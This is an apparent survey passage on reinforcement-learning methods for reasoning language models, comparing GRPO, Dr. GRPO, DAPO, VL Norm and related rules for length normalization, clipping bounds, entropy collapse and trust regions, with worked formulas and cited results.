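Liu and colleagues, who proposed Dr. GRPO, argue that the factor $1/T_i$ biases the policy towards short correct answers and long wrong ones. Dividing by length gives each token a larger update when a correct answer is short and a smaller penalty when a wrong answer is long.

Without clipping, GRPO's update for a response of $T$ tokens is $(\hat A/T)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, the same as REINFORCE's update for a reward of $\hat A/T$. A wrong response with an advantage of −1 therefore gets a reward of −0.01 if it has 100 tokens and −0.001 if it has 1,000, so the policy can reduce its penalty by making wrong answers longer.

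For right answers the pull is in the other direction. The advantages in a group sum to zero, so if right and wrong responses have similar lengths, the two pulls have equal weight, and this argument alone does not predict whether the average response gets longer. This may be why descriptions of the bias differ. In *Part I*, the comparison of training techniques, Liu and colleagues describe the same rule as a possible bias towards brevity.

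Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, object that a longer response increases the numerator as well as the denominator by adding token terms to the sum. That is true of the size of the loss, but the direction of the update still follows $\hat A/T$. They argue instead that a negative advantage lowers the probability of the token that ends a response, making the policy more likely to continue at that point. However, the same update also lowers the probability of every earlier token that continued the response. With equal token weights and an unbiased baseline, these effects cancel on average unless length affects correctness.

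PPO's formula does not divide by response length, but its implementations often did. In March 2025, Liu and colleagues examined five open-source codebases (TRL, OpenRLHF, verl, SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero) and found the division in all of them. Some of this code predated GRPO. Liu and colleagues suspect that programmers carried the division over from pretraining, where it is harmless because every sequence fills a context of fixed length.

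Dividing by the response length $T$ has a similar effect in PPO with the usual $\lambda = 0.95$. The final reward strongly affects only about the last 20 tokens, so its total contribution hardly grows with length, and the average penalty for a long wrong answer is small. Fatemi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with PPO on four olympiad problems that it never solved. Every response got a reward of −0.5, yet responses grew longer as the loss fell.

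### Training with and without the division

Liu and colleagues compared GRPO with Dr. GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B, using questions from MATH. Under both methods, responses lengthened as the reward rose. Once the reward began to level off, they kept lengthening under GRPO but stopped under Dr. GRPO. On five test benchmarks, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were much shorter than GRPO's, and accuracy was similar. A Llama-3.2-3B model with extra mathematical pretraining showed the same difference in length. These plotted results support the argument, but Dr. GRPO also removes the division by $\sigma$, and the comparison does not separate the effects of the two changes.

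The paper's best-known run used Dr. GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the harder MATH questions for 27 hours on eight A100 processors. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American invitational competition, the model solved 13 problems (43.3%), up from 5 (16.7%) before training. Its average over five benchmarks rose from 26.5% to 51.4%, but the untrained model already averaged 38.2% when it got the questions without a prompt template, so part of the gain was recovery from a template that suited it badly. The run shows that a recipe that needs little compute can work well, but it doesn't show how much the new divisor helped, because there was no GRPO run at the same size to compare it with.

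Longer wrong answers are weak evidence of the bias without such a comparison, because hard questions call for longer answers and also produce more errors. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) reports that wrong responses tended to be longer than right ones when GRPO trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model. But Fatemi and colleagues found the same in Phi-4, which is not a reasoning model. On a 500-problem MATH test, its wrong answers averaged 1,107 tokens and its right ones 529.

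Figures from DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning directly from a pretrained base, also suggest other causes of growth in response length. Liu and colleagues measured the length, in characters, of its answers to 500 MATH questions.

| | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 621 | 1,039 |
| After | 4,965 | 8,206 |

Right and wrong answers both grew to about eight times their original length. Dividing by length favours short right answers, so if it had been the main cause of the growth, right answers should have become shorter. The comparison is imperfect, because the trained model also answers harder questions correctly, but it is hard to attribute so large an increase to the division by length.

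### DAPO's reason for equal token weights

*DAPO* has the opposite concern, that training should let good responses grow long. Under GRPO's rule, each token of a long, high-quality response has little influence, so the model is slower to learn the reasoning in it. Very long responses also often contained gibberish and repetition, which GRPO penalised too weakly, and entropy and response length rose in an unhealthy way. *DAPO* weights all tokens equally, so a pattern that lowers the reward gets the same penalty per token in short and long responses. The change added little accuracy in its runs, but *DAPO* credits it with more stable training and healthier growth in length.

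The two papers thus agree about long wrong answers and differ mainly in their goals for long right ones. Weighting all tokens equally serves both goals but makes the gradients noisier.

He, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *VL Norm*, sampled 128 responses to one question and found that the variance of a response's gradient grows roughly in proportion to its length. If every response has the same expected gradient, the noise relative to the signal is proportional to

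$$\Big(\sum_i \frac{1}{T_i}\Big)^{-1/2} \text{ for GRPO}, \qquad \frac{1}{G}\Big(\sum_i T_i\Big)^{1/2} \text{ for DAPO and Dr. GRPO}.$$

For the four responses in the first table, these are 8.0 and 11.2, so equal token weights give 39% more relative noise. The formulas' assumption fails when length is related to correctness, which is the case that matters for the length bias.

Their own rule, VL Norm, multiplies the summed gradient of response $i$ by

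$$\frac{1}{M}\cdot\frac{1/T_i}{\sum_j 1/T_j}.$$

He and colleagues call this unbiased, but only because they treat the lengths as fixed. Within a group, the relative weights are the same as GRPO's, so each token of a long wrong answer still gets a small penalty. Unlike GRPO's, the weights add up to the same total in every group, which keeps updates from shrinking as responses lengthen.

The rules were tested with identical advantages on Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. The accuracies are for the best checkpoint of each run.

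| | Countdown, 3B | Countdown, 7B | Mathematics, 3B | Mathematics, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO's rule | 81.1% | 82.7% | 50.9% | 57.3% |
| DAPO's rule | 80.0% | 80.4% | 50.5% | 57.8% |
| Constant divisor | 78.1% | 79.0% | 50.2% | 57.6% |
| VL Norm | 84.7% | 82.1% | 50.6% | 59.0% |

On Countdown, where responses often exceeded the length limit, GRPO's rule beat both forms of equal weighting, which also produced sudden rises in entropy. On mathematics, the three older rules scored within a point of one another. Removing the length bias evidently does not guarantee higher accuracy, and it adds the most noise where response lengths vary most.

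### Averaging right and wrong responses separately

*Balanced Aggregation* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2026) raises another objection to equal token weights. If wrong responses are longer on average, they supply more tokens and so get more of the total weight, an effect the paper calls *sign-length coupling*. In the four-response example, the wrong responses have 1,100 of the 2,000 tokens, so they get 55% of the weight under DAPO's rule, compared with 50% under GRPO's.

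Balanced Aggregation takes one token average over the right responses and another over the wrong ones. It then combines them according to the number of responses of each kind. With $k$ right responses, the objective is

$$\frac{k}{G}\cdot\frac{\sum_{i\ \text{right}}\sum_t \ell_{i,t}}{\sum_{i\ \text{right}} T_i} + \frac{G-k}{G}\cdot\frac{\sum_{i\ \text{wrong}}\sum_t \ell_{i,t}}{\sum_{i\ \text{wrong}} T_i}.$$

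In the example, every token of a right response gets +0.00056 and every token of a wrong one gets −0.00045, so the 100-token and 1,000-token wrong responses again get the same penalty per token. As groups, the right and wrong responses each have half the total weight.

The coupling is probably not a bias in the usual sense. The gradient of expected accuracy gives all tokens equal weight, so longer wrong responses should have more total weight. Huang and colleagues point out that the loss stayed far above zero during training under token averaging and near zero under the other two rules. This difference follows from the arithmetic of averaging. At the first gradient step every probability ratio is 1, so the loss in the example is $0.55 - 0.45 = 0.10$ under DAPO's rule and zero under the others. The value of the loss therefore reflects the gap in length and doesn't measure the quality of the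 gradient.

Balanced Aggregation also keeps some of the original length bias. If a group has only one wrong response, the average over wrong responses is just the average within that response. Making that response longer therefore reduces the penalty on each token as much as it does in GRPO.

Huang and colleagues trained with each rule for 500 steps with groups of 16, on DAPO's 17,000 problems and on Polaris, a set of about 53,000. Each cell below gives the highest accuracy during training and then the accuracy at the last step, averaged over six benchmarks.

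| | GRPO's rule | Token average | Balanced Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO data | 35.8% / 34.5% | 36.0% / 33.6% | 36.3% / 34.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Polaris | 34.1% / 31.7% | 35.4% / 32.9% | 34.2% / 33.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DAPO data | 49.5% / 44.8% | 48.8% / 43.6% | 49.3% / 47.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Polaris | 48.1% / 46.1% | 48.4% / 43.5% | 48.8% / 46.4% |

Balanced Aggregation had the best final accuracy in three of the four settings, but it led by more than 0.3 points in only one of them, and Huang and colleagues report no repeated runs. Its clearest advantage is over the token average, which lost the most accuracy between its peak and the end of training.

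They argue that which of the older rules does better depends on response lengths. Token averaging should do better when lengths vary widely but right and wrong responses have similar average lengths, because GRPO's rule then gives too little weight to many long responses. GRPO's rule should do better when lengths vary little overall but wrong responses are clearly longer. The lengths therefore favored token averaging for the 7-billion-parameter model and GRPO's rule for the smaller one. The scores only partly agree, since GRPO's rule finished ahead for the larger model on DAPO's data and token averaging had the higher peak for the smaller one on Polaris. Two models, with different length limits, are also too few to establish the explanation.

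### Responses cut off at the length limit

Weighting every token equally gives the most influence to the longest responses, which are those that the trainer cuts off at the length limit. If one response in a group of 16 runs to 20,480 tokens and the others average 4,000, it has 25% of the weight under DAPO's printed rule, compared with 6% under GRPO's.

A response cut off by the length limit before it gives an answer normally scores as wrong. *DAPO* argues that this adds noise, because the reasoning before the cutoff may have been sound. Its first remedy, *overlong filtering*, masks the loss of truncated responses so that their tokens contribute no gradient. This made training more stable and raised accuracy on AIME, but it leaves nothing to discourage the policy from running into the limit.

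The second remedy, a *soft overlong punishment*, starts before the limit. DAPO expects responses of up to 16,384 tokens and allows another 4,096, which gives the hard limit of 20,480. For a response of $T$ tokens, it adds to the reward

$$R_{\text{length}} = \begin{cases} 0 & T \le 16{,}384, \\[2pt] \dfrac{16{,}384 - T}{4{,}096} & 16{,}384 < T \le 20{,}480, \\[4pt] -1 & T > 20{,}480. \end{cases}$$

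A right answer of 18,432 tokens thus earns 0.5 instead of 1, and a response cut off at the limit earns −2 instead of −1. If these two are in a group with a shorter right answer, which earns 1, and a shorter wrong one, which earns −1, the advantages are +1.15 for the short right answer, +0.73 for the long one, −0.52 for the short wrong answer and −1.36 for the truncated response. The policy still learns from the long right answer, but less. In a group where most answers are right and short, a right answer close to the limit can get a negative advantage.

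He and colleagues tried both remedies in a full DAPO setup on Countdown with the 3-billion-parameter model, and neither helped. Filtering led to the longest responses and the soft penalty to the shortest, which they think limited exploration. Replacing the token average with VL Norm, without either remedy, gave the best accuracy, 91.3%. However, their penalty was much harsher than DAPO's. It covered 2,048 tokens of a 3,072-token limit, so if it was placed as in DAPO, it began after a third of the allowed length, whereas DAPO's begins after four fifths.

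## Clipping and the wider upper bound in DAPO

Loss aggregation gives every token a weight, and clipping then sets some of those weights to zero. GRPO uses PPO's clipping rule unchanged, with the same bound on both sides. DAPO lets a token's probability rise by 28% before clipping applies, but fall by only 20%. It uses this change, called *Clip-Higher*, to counter entropy collapse.

### Which tokens lose their gradient

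For a token with probability ratio $\rho$ and advantage $\hat A$, the objective is

$$\min\big(\rho\hat A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\ 1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},\ 1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})\,\hat A\big).$$

Outside the bounds, the clipped expression is constant, so a token contributes no gradient when that expression is the smaller of the two. The table uses DAPO's values, $\varepsilon_{\text{low}} = 0.2$ and $\varepsilon_{\text{high}} = 0.28$.

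| Advantage | Ratio | Unclipped expression | Clipped expression | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1.5 (above the upper bound) | 1.5 | 1.28 | zero |
| +1 | 0.5 (below the lower bound) | 0.5 | 0.8 | kept |
| −1 | 0.5 (below the lower bound) | −0.5 | −0.8 | zero |
| −1 | 1.5 (above the upper bound) | −1.5 | −1.28 | kept |

Between the bounds the two expressions are equal and the token keeps its gradient. Since $\nabla\rho = \rho\,\nabla\log\pi$, the gradient for one token is

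$$m\,\rho\,\hat A\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t), \qquad m = \begin{cases} 0 & \hat A > 0 \text{ and } \rho > 1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}}, \\ 0 & \hat A < 0 \text{ and } \rho < 1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}}, \\ 1 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

In *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025) express clipping as a mask $m$ over tokens. As in PPO, a token whose probability has moved in the wrong direction keeps its gradient, so the update pulls the probability back.

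### When clipping acts

Every ratio is 1 at the first update after sampling. Clipping therefore has little effect in a recipe with one update per batch, such as DeepSeekMath's original run, and widening a bound would change almost nothing.

*DAPO* samples 16 responses to each of 512 prompts, which gives a batch of 8,192 responses, and makes 16 updates per batch with 512 responses each. If the trainer goes through the batch once, as these numbers imply, each response is used in only one update. By the last update, 15 updates on other responses have changed the policy. Clipping then skips the tokens that those updates have pushed past a bound, so a skipped token never contributes its own gradient.

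The bound also does not strictly limit the ratio, because the mask depends on the ratio *before* the update. A token with a positive advantage and a ratio of 1.27 still gets its full gradient, and a large step can raise that ratio to 1.5.

Clipping usually affects fewer than 1% of tokens in GRPO training, according to Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, and it never affected more than 0.2% in their runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Removing it can still destabilize training. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, on rewards assigned by coin flip regardless of the answer. Without clipping, the model's accuracy on MATH problems rose 11 points in the first 100 steps, to 76.6%. (Researchers disagree about why random rewards can raise accuracy at all.) At about step 150 its gradients exploded, and accuracy fell sharply. Jin, Gao and colleagues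 (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, did not see this instability when they removed clipping from a GRPO run with true rewards and few updates per batch.

### DAPO's argument for a higher upper bound

*DAPO* compares two tokens with positive advantages under the usual bound of 0.2. A token with probability 0.01 can rise to 0.012 before clipping applies. For a token at 0.9, the bound is 1.08, which no probability can reach, so clipping never limits its increase. The same is true of every token with probability above $1/1.2 \approx 0.83$. The rule therefore lets likely tokens become even more likely while limiting the increase for unlikely tokens that turned out well. In *BandPO*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) make the same objection to any fixed ratio bound and derive bounds from a divergence instead.

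Raising the bound to 0.28 lets the rare token reach 0.0128 instead of 0.012. A difference of 0.0008 cannot matter much in one batch, so any effect has to build up over many. As an illustration, suppose a token starts at 0.01 and rises exactly to its bound in every batch. It then needs 22 batches to pass 0.5 with a bound of 0.2, and 16 with a bound of 0.28:

$$\frac{\log 50}{\log 1.2} = 21.5, \qquad \frac{\log 50}{\log 1.28} = 15.8.$$

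Real tokens overshoot, fall back or go unsampled, so these are not predictions.

If a token's probability rises to the upper bound in one batch and falls to the lower bound in the next, it ends at $1.2 \times 0.8 = 0.96$ of its starting value under the symmetric rule and at $1.28 \times 0.8 = 1.024$ under DAPO's. If this kept happening to a rare token, its probability would slowly shrink toward zero under the symmetric rule but slowly grow under DAPO's.

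*DAPO* supports the argument with two measurements. Entropy fell quickly early in training without Clip-Higher, but stayed higher with it, and the responses were more varied. The tokens that the upper bound clipped had a mean probability below 0.2. Hao and colleagues counted clipping events in the first ten steps of a GRPO run and also found them mostly on low-probability tokens. This is partly arithmetic, since a token with a probability above 0.83 would have to exceed a probability of 1 to be clipped from above. These results show that the bound restrains rare tokens, but not that those tokens were useful. *DAPO* attributes an accuracy gain of only two points to Clip-Higher.

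DAPO keeps $\varepsilon_{\text{low}}$ at 0.2. According to the paper, a larger value would push the probabilities of unlikely tokens towards zero, leaving the policy with fewer responses to sample from.

### Why entropy falls without clipping

Entropy collapse has causes other than clipping, and clipping is probably not the main one. *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes training Qwen2.5-7B with fresh samples at every step and no clipped objective. Entropy still fell throughout training.

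Their explanation starts from the *logits*, the raw scores $z_a$ that the model turns into next-token probabilities $\pi_a$. Differentiating the entropy gives $\partial H/\partial z_a = -\pi_a(\log\pi_a + H)$. If an update changes each logit by a small amount $\Delta z_a$, then

$$\Delta H \approx -\sum_a \pi_a(\log\pi_a + H)\,\Delta z_a = -\mathrm{Cov}_{a\sim\pi}(\log\pi_a,\ \Delta z_a).$$

In an idealised version of policy gradient, each logit moves in proportion to its token's advantage. Entropy then falls when likely tokens tend to have high advantages, and rises when unlikely ones do. Hao and colleagues sort the possibilities into four quadrants:

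| | Likely token | Unlikely token |
|---|---|---|
| Positive advantage | entropy falls | entropy rises |
| Negative advantage | entropy rises | entropy falls |

The quantity $\log\pi_a + H$ is positive for likely tokens, those with probability above $e^{-H}$, and negative for unlikely ones. For two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.325 and the threshold is 0.72. Raising the likely token's logit by 0.1 lowers entropy by about 0.02, and raising the unlikely token's logit by 0.1 increases it by about the same amount.

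Sampling mostly picks likely tokens, so right answers consist mainly of likely tokens with positive advantages, and reinforcing them lowers entropy. Hao and colleagues tested this and found that entropy collapsed rapidly when they trained on only the right responses and stayed high when they trained on only the wrong ones. Masking 10% of the tokens in either entropy-lowering quadrant raised entropy, as did doubling the weight of 10% of the tokens in either entropy-raising quadrant.

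Cui and colleagues found that the covariance stayed positive throughout training and closely followed the fall in entropy. It was larger on easy prompts, where the model's confidence better predicts correctness. A few tokens had far higher values than the rest, with the top 0.02% averaging 5.65 at the first step, compared with 0.003 over all tokens. The covariance predicts changes in entropy much less well for single tokens than for whole batches. When Hao and colleagues compared it with the measured entropy change at individual tokens, the rank correlation was between 0.04 and 0.08 for three models. Their own estimate, which accounts for the entropy at each position, reached 0.61 to 0.72.

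### The two bounds have opposite effects

The quadrants also show how each bound affects entropy. Clipping mostly affects unlikely tokens. The upper bound lowers entropy by removing updates that would make some of these tokens more probable, while the lower bound raises it by removing updates that would make some of them even less probable. Widening a bound weakens its effect, so entropy should rise with a larger $\varepsilon_{\text{high}}$ and fall with a larger $\varepsilon_{\text{low}}$.

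Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, prove this for a simplified policy with a separate logit for every token in every context. The proof requires one dominant token at each position. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and small steps, that token needs about 98.6% of the probability. In a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, 63% of positions had a token with at least 99% before training, and 86% did after 360 steps. The theorem covers most positions, but not those where several tokens are plausible. The dominant token does matter, because clipping left entropy roughly constant when Park and colleagues started from random weights, where all tokens are about equally likely.

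Training with random rewards separates the effect of clipping from that of learning. Because the advantages are then unrelated to the tokens, the covariance averages zero, and any steady change in entropy must come from clipping or from smaller, second-order effects. With both bounds at 0.2, Park and colleagues saw entropy fall in Qwen, Llama and Olmo models, so the upper bound had the stronger effect. Chen and colleagues saw the same fall in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but entropy rose when they removed clipping. They attribute the rise to a second-order effect. When a policy chooses between two options, random updates lower its entropy on average if the more likely option has a probability below 0.824, and raise it if that probability is higher.

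The most direct test used true rewards and the ordinary optimizer. Park and colleagues updated a 3-billion-parameter model once, copied the model and the optimizer's state, and made the second update in four ways: with no clipping, with only the lower bound, with only the upper bound, and with both. They then measured each resulting model's entropy on the same texts.

| Clipping in the second update | Change in entropy compared with no clipping |
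|---|---|
| Lower bound only | +0.00054 |
| Upper bound only | −0.00157 |
| Both bounds | −0.00094 |

Since nothing but the clipping differed, it must have caused the changes. They are tiny, but they come from a single update.

The effects are large over whole runs. Jin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DAPO's problems with several pairs of bounds. Raising $\varepsilon_{\text{high}}$ to 0.28 stopped the entropy collapse and made entropy grow. Raising $\varepsilon_{\text{low}}$ to 0.28 produced the worst collapse, while lowering it to 0.12 kept entropy above the default run's. Removing clipping left entropy below the Clip-Higher run's, as one would expect if the lower bound helps preserve it. In Hao and colleagues' runs, an $\varepsilon_{\text{low}}$ of 0.1 was enough to make entropy rise throughout training. A tighter lower bound is therefore an alternative to Clip-Higher.

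Jin and colleagues compared training with one, two and four updates per batch. With more updates, entropy fell faster under the default bounds and rose faster under Clip-Higher. The extra updates raised the training reward but added less than one point to average accuracy on the mathematics tests.

### Does higher entropy improve results?

The experiments above establish that clipping changes entropy. Whether entropy in turn changes accuracy is much less clear.

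The case that it does rests largely on a regularity that Cui and colleagues found in 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. In runs of 2,400 steps without any measure to protect entropy, the first 200 steps accounted for 73% of the loss of entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy. Accuracy $R$ followed entropy $H$ along the curve

$$R = b - a\,e^{H},$$

with constants $a$ and $b$ that depended on the model and the data but not on which of three training algorithms they used. A curve fitted to the first 36 steps predicted accuracy over the next 200 with a typical error of 0.9 points on mathematics and 1.2 on programming. They read the curve as a trade, in which the policy spends entropy to buy accuracy and reaches a ceiling of $b - a$ when none is left.

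A good fit can't establish this, because accuracy rises and entropy falls during ordinary training, so each predicts the other even if neither affects the other. Jin and colleagues separated the two by adding an entropy bonus whenever entropy fell below its value before training. After an initial drop, entropy returned to that value and fluctuated around it, yet accuracy on AIME 2024 kept rising and overtook that of the run without the bonus. Accuracy can therefore improve without a lasting loss of entropy.

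However, preserving entropy does not guarantee better results. Cui and colleagues also tried an entropy bonus with a fixed coefficient. Coefficients of 0.001 or less had little effect, and 0.01 made entropy explode. A coefficient of 0.005 kept entropy stable but gave no better accuracy than other settings. A KL penalty towards the starting model also stabilised entropy, but accuracy got worse.

They had more success targeting the few tokens with very high covariance. *Clip-Cov* randomly selects high-covariance tokens, amounting to 0.02% of all tokens, and drops their gradients. *KL-Cov* penalises changes to the tokens with the highest covariance, the top 0.2% for the smaller model below and the top 0.02% for the larger. The figures below are their averages over seven mathematics benchmarks.

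| | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6% | 45.8% |
| GRPO with Clip-Higher | 38.8% | 47.2% |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4% | 50.3% |
| KL-Cov | 40.6% | 52.2% |

Clip-Higher raised entropy and helped early on, but training later became unstable and accuracy declined. On the larger model, it raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 21.8% to 35.6% but lowered it on a 500-problem MATH test from 84.2% to 77.2%. Across their own interventions, Cui and colleagues saw no relationship between entropy and accuracy. Hao and colleagues varied the clipping bounds and got worse results at both extremes. A policy with very high entropy produces responses so random that few are correct, which leaves little to learn from.

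The evidence is better for the narrower claim that higher entropy helps a model solve a problem at least once in many attempts. Park and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct three times with each of three clipping rules, then tested the trained models on four mathematics benchmarks with 32 attempts per problem.

| | Solved at least once in 32 attempts | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Both bounds at 0.2 | 53.5% ± 2.7 | 38.0% ± 1.0 |
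| No upper bound | 58.5% ± 2.6 | 38.2% ± 3.1 |
| No lower bound | 50.2% ± 4.7 | 35.6% ± 1.8 |

Removing the upper bound, which raises entropy, made the model solve more problems at least once but did not change its average accuracy. In 15 more runs with a smaller model and different pairs of bounds, entropy correlated strongly with the share of problems solved at least once but showed no clear correlation with average accuracy. Jin and colleagues also found mostly weak correlations between entropy and average accuracy. The correlations ranged from −0.15 to 0.42 on five mathematics benchmarks, but the correlation was −0.89 on a programming benchmark and 0.63 on a test of following instructions.

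Higher entropy has therefore accompanied better average accuracy in some runs, but nobody has shown that it causes the improvement. Even the gain over many attempts could come from either the change in entropy or the change in which tokens the policy learns from, because changing a clipping bound affects both. Total entropy collapse does harm, because a policy that writes the same response 16 times gets the same reward each time and learns nothing from the group. This is a reason to avoid very low entropy, but it doesn't show that more entropy is always better.

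### Soft clipping

Clip-Higher moves the point at which a token's gradient drops to zero, but the drop is still sudden. *Soft clipping* instead reduces the weight of tokens beyond the bounds, so they still contribute to the gradient. Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026) compare several such methods in *From log π to π* and propose their own, DGPO (Decoupled Gradient Policy Optimization).

An earlier method, CISPO, keeps the weight on $\hat A\,\nabla\log\pi$ constant at $1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}}$ below the lower bound and at $1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}}$ above the upper bound. Fu and colleagues object that this is unstable for penalised tokens whose probability is already falling. If $\varepsilon_{\text{low}} = 0.2$, the weight below the lower bound is 0.8. Since $\nabla\log\pi = \nabla\pi/\pi$, this equals a weight of $0.8/\pi$ on $\nabla\pi$, which grows without limit as $\pi$ approaches zero.

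The growing weight is less dangerous than it looks, because $\nabla\pi$ shrinks in proportion to $\pi$. The gradient with respect to the logits therefore stays bounded. The practical problem is that this gradient doesn't shrink as the token becomes rarer. When the token's probability has fallen to a tenth of its old value, the unclipped objective would give it a weight of 0.1, but CISPO still gives it 0.8.

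DGPO makes the weight decay smoothly from the bound. For penalised tokens below the lower bound and rewarded tokens above the upper one, the weights on $\hat A\,\nabla\log\pi$ are

$$\frac{\rho^{\,n+1}}{(1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}})^{n}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad (1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})^{1/m}\,\rho^{\,1-1/m},$$

where $n$ and $m$ are positive whole numbers. With DAPO's bounds, the methods give these weights:

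| | $\rho = 0.5$, penalised | $\rho = 0.1$, penalised | $\rho = 2$, rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clipping | 0.5 | 0.1 | 2 |
| GRPO or DAPO | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CISPO | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.28 |
| DGPO, $n = m = 1$ | 0.31 | 0.01 | 1.28 |
| DGPO, $n = 1$, $m = 2$ | 0.31 | 0.01 | 1.6 |

At a ratio of 0.1, ordinary clipping gives a weight of zero, which is closer to the unclipped value than CISPO's weight is. DGPO's weight is close to both zero and the unclipped value.

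Soft clipping also changes entropy by restoring gradients outside the clipping bounds. Restoring them for penalised tokens below the lower bound lowers entropy, because those tokens are mostly unlikely ones, while restoring them for rewarded tokens above the upper bound raises it. Fu and colleagues warn that DGPO with $n = m = 1$ may lose entropy quickly. Raising $n$ reduces the entropy lost through penalised tokens, and raising $m$ increases the entropy gained through rewarded ones. They report that DGPO is more accurate than GRPO and the earlier soft-clipping methods on mathematics benchmarks, for distilled Qwen models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters. Because $n$ and $m$ also shift the balance between the two kinds of update, it is unclear whether the smooth decay itself caused the gain.

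## Where ratio clipping fails: rare tokens, old samples and mismatched software

Clipping is a substitute for an explicit trust region, but it depends only on the probability ratio of the sampled token. That ratio can be very large even if the policy has barely changed, and it can stay close to 1 after a large change.

### The bound behind the trust region

Let $\mu$ be the policy that sampled a response of $T$ tokens and $\pi$ the policy after some updates. Estimating the expected reward of $\pi$ from this response requires multiplying its reward by the product of all $T$ token ratios $\pi/\mu$. This product is extremely noisy, so PPO and GRPO in effect add up each token's change instead. If two tokens each have a ratio of 1.2, the product is 1.44 and the sum gives 1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.4. With 1,000 tokens at a ratio of 1.001 each, the product is 2.72 and the sum gives only 2.

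A trust region keeps this error small by limiting the distance between $\pi$ and $\mu$. A convenient measure is the *total variation*,

$$D_{\text{TV}} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_a \big|\mu(a \mid s) - \pi(a \mid s)\big|,$$

which is the amount of probability that has moved between tokens. It is 0.1 for a shift from 50/50 to 60/40. Let $D_{\max}$ be the largest total variation after any text, and $\xi$ the largest absolute reward. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, prove that

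$$J(\pi) - J(\mu) \ \ge\ L(\pi) - 2\xi\,T(T-1)\,D_{\max}^2, \qquad L(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\Big[R(x,y)\sum_t(\rho_t-1)\Big].$$

Here $L(\pi)$ is the improvement that the sum predicts. If $L(\pi)$ exceeds the penalty, the true expected reward must rise. The penalty contains $T(T-1)$ because changing one token changes the context for every later token.

This guarantee is too loose to be useful for long responses. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* that with 4,096 tokens and a KL divergence of 0.0001 per token, the classical bound allows an error of 1,677 on a reward that cannot exceed 1. Their sharper bounds reduce this to 8.2, or to 4.1 if the total variation is smaller than the KL divergence alone implies. They call the result non-vacuous, but the improvement predicted by the sum would still have to exceed 4.1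 to guarantee a real improvement, which can be at most 1. The theory is therefore a reason to limit divergence, especially in long responses, but it doesn't give a usable threshold.

### Why one token's ratio is a poor measure

Total variation is half the average of $|\rho - 1|$ over tokens sampled from $\mu$. Clipping compares $|\rho - 1|$ for a single sampled token with a fixed bound. Qi and colleagues object that this value depends mostly on how likely the token was.

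| Probability when sampled | Probability now | Ratio | Probability moved | Bounds of 0.8 and 1.28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 100 | 0.0099 | exceeded |
| 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.19 | respected |

The second change moves 19 times as much probability as the first, yet only the first triggers clipping.

Their method, DPPO (Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization), keeps the structure of clipping but replaces the test. The mask on a token's gradient becomes

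$$m = \begin{cases} 0 & \hat A > 0,\ \rho > 1 \text{ and } D > \delta, \\ 0 & \hat A < 0,\ \rho < 1 \text{ and } D > \delta, \\ 1 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $D$ is a divergence between the two next-token distributions and $\delta$ a threshold. Computing $D$ over a whole vocabulary takes too much memory. The *binary* version therefore lumps together all tokens except the sampled one, which reduces total variation to $|\mu(y_t \mid s_t) - \pi(y_t \mid s_t)|$. This can miss shifts among the other tokens. A second version tracks the 20 likeliest tokens separately, which in one run held between 99.4% and 99.9% of the probability. The two versions trained about equally well, so the simple one seems to be enough.

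Limiting a divergence does not always solve the problem with rare tokens. *A Unified Framework for Rethinking Policy Divergence Measures in GRPO* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) limits the one-sample estimate $\rho - 1 - \log\rho$, the same K3 formula that GRPO uses for its KL penalty. The paper proves that this is equivalent to ratio clipping with an upper bound farther from 1 than the lower bound. For example, a lower bound of 0.8 corresponds to an upper bound of 1.23. This gives a principled reason for some asymmetry, though less than DAPO's. But the test still depends only on the ratio, so it treats rare and common tokens alike.

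*Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) rewrites DPPO's binary rule as a ratio bound of $|\rho - 1| \le \delta/\mu(y_t \mid s_t)$, which is looser for less likely tokens. With $\delta = 0.2$, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise to 0.21, whereas DAPO's clipping stops it at 0.0128. A token with a probability of 0.99 can fall to 0.79, which is almost the same limit as under ordinary clipping.

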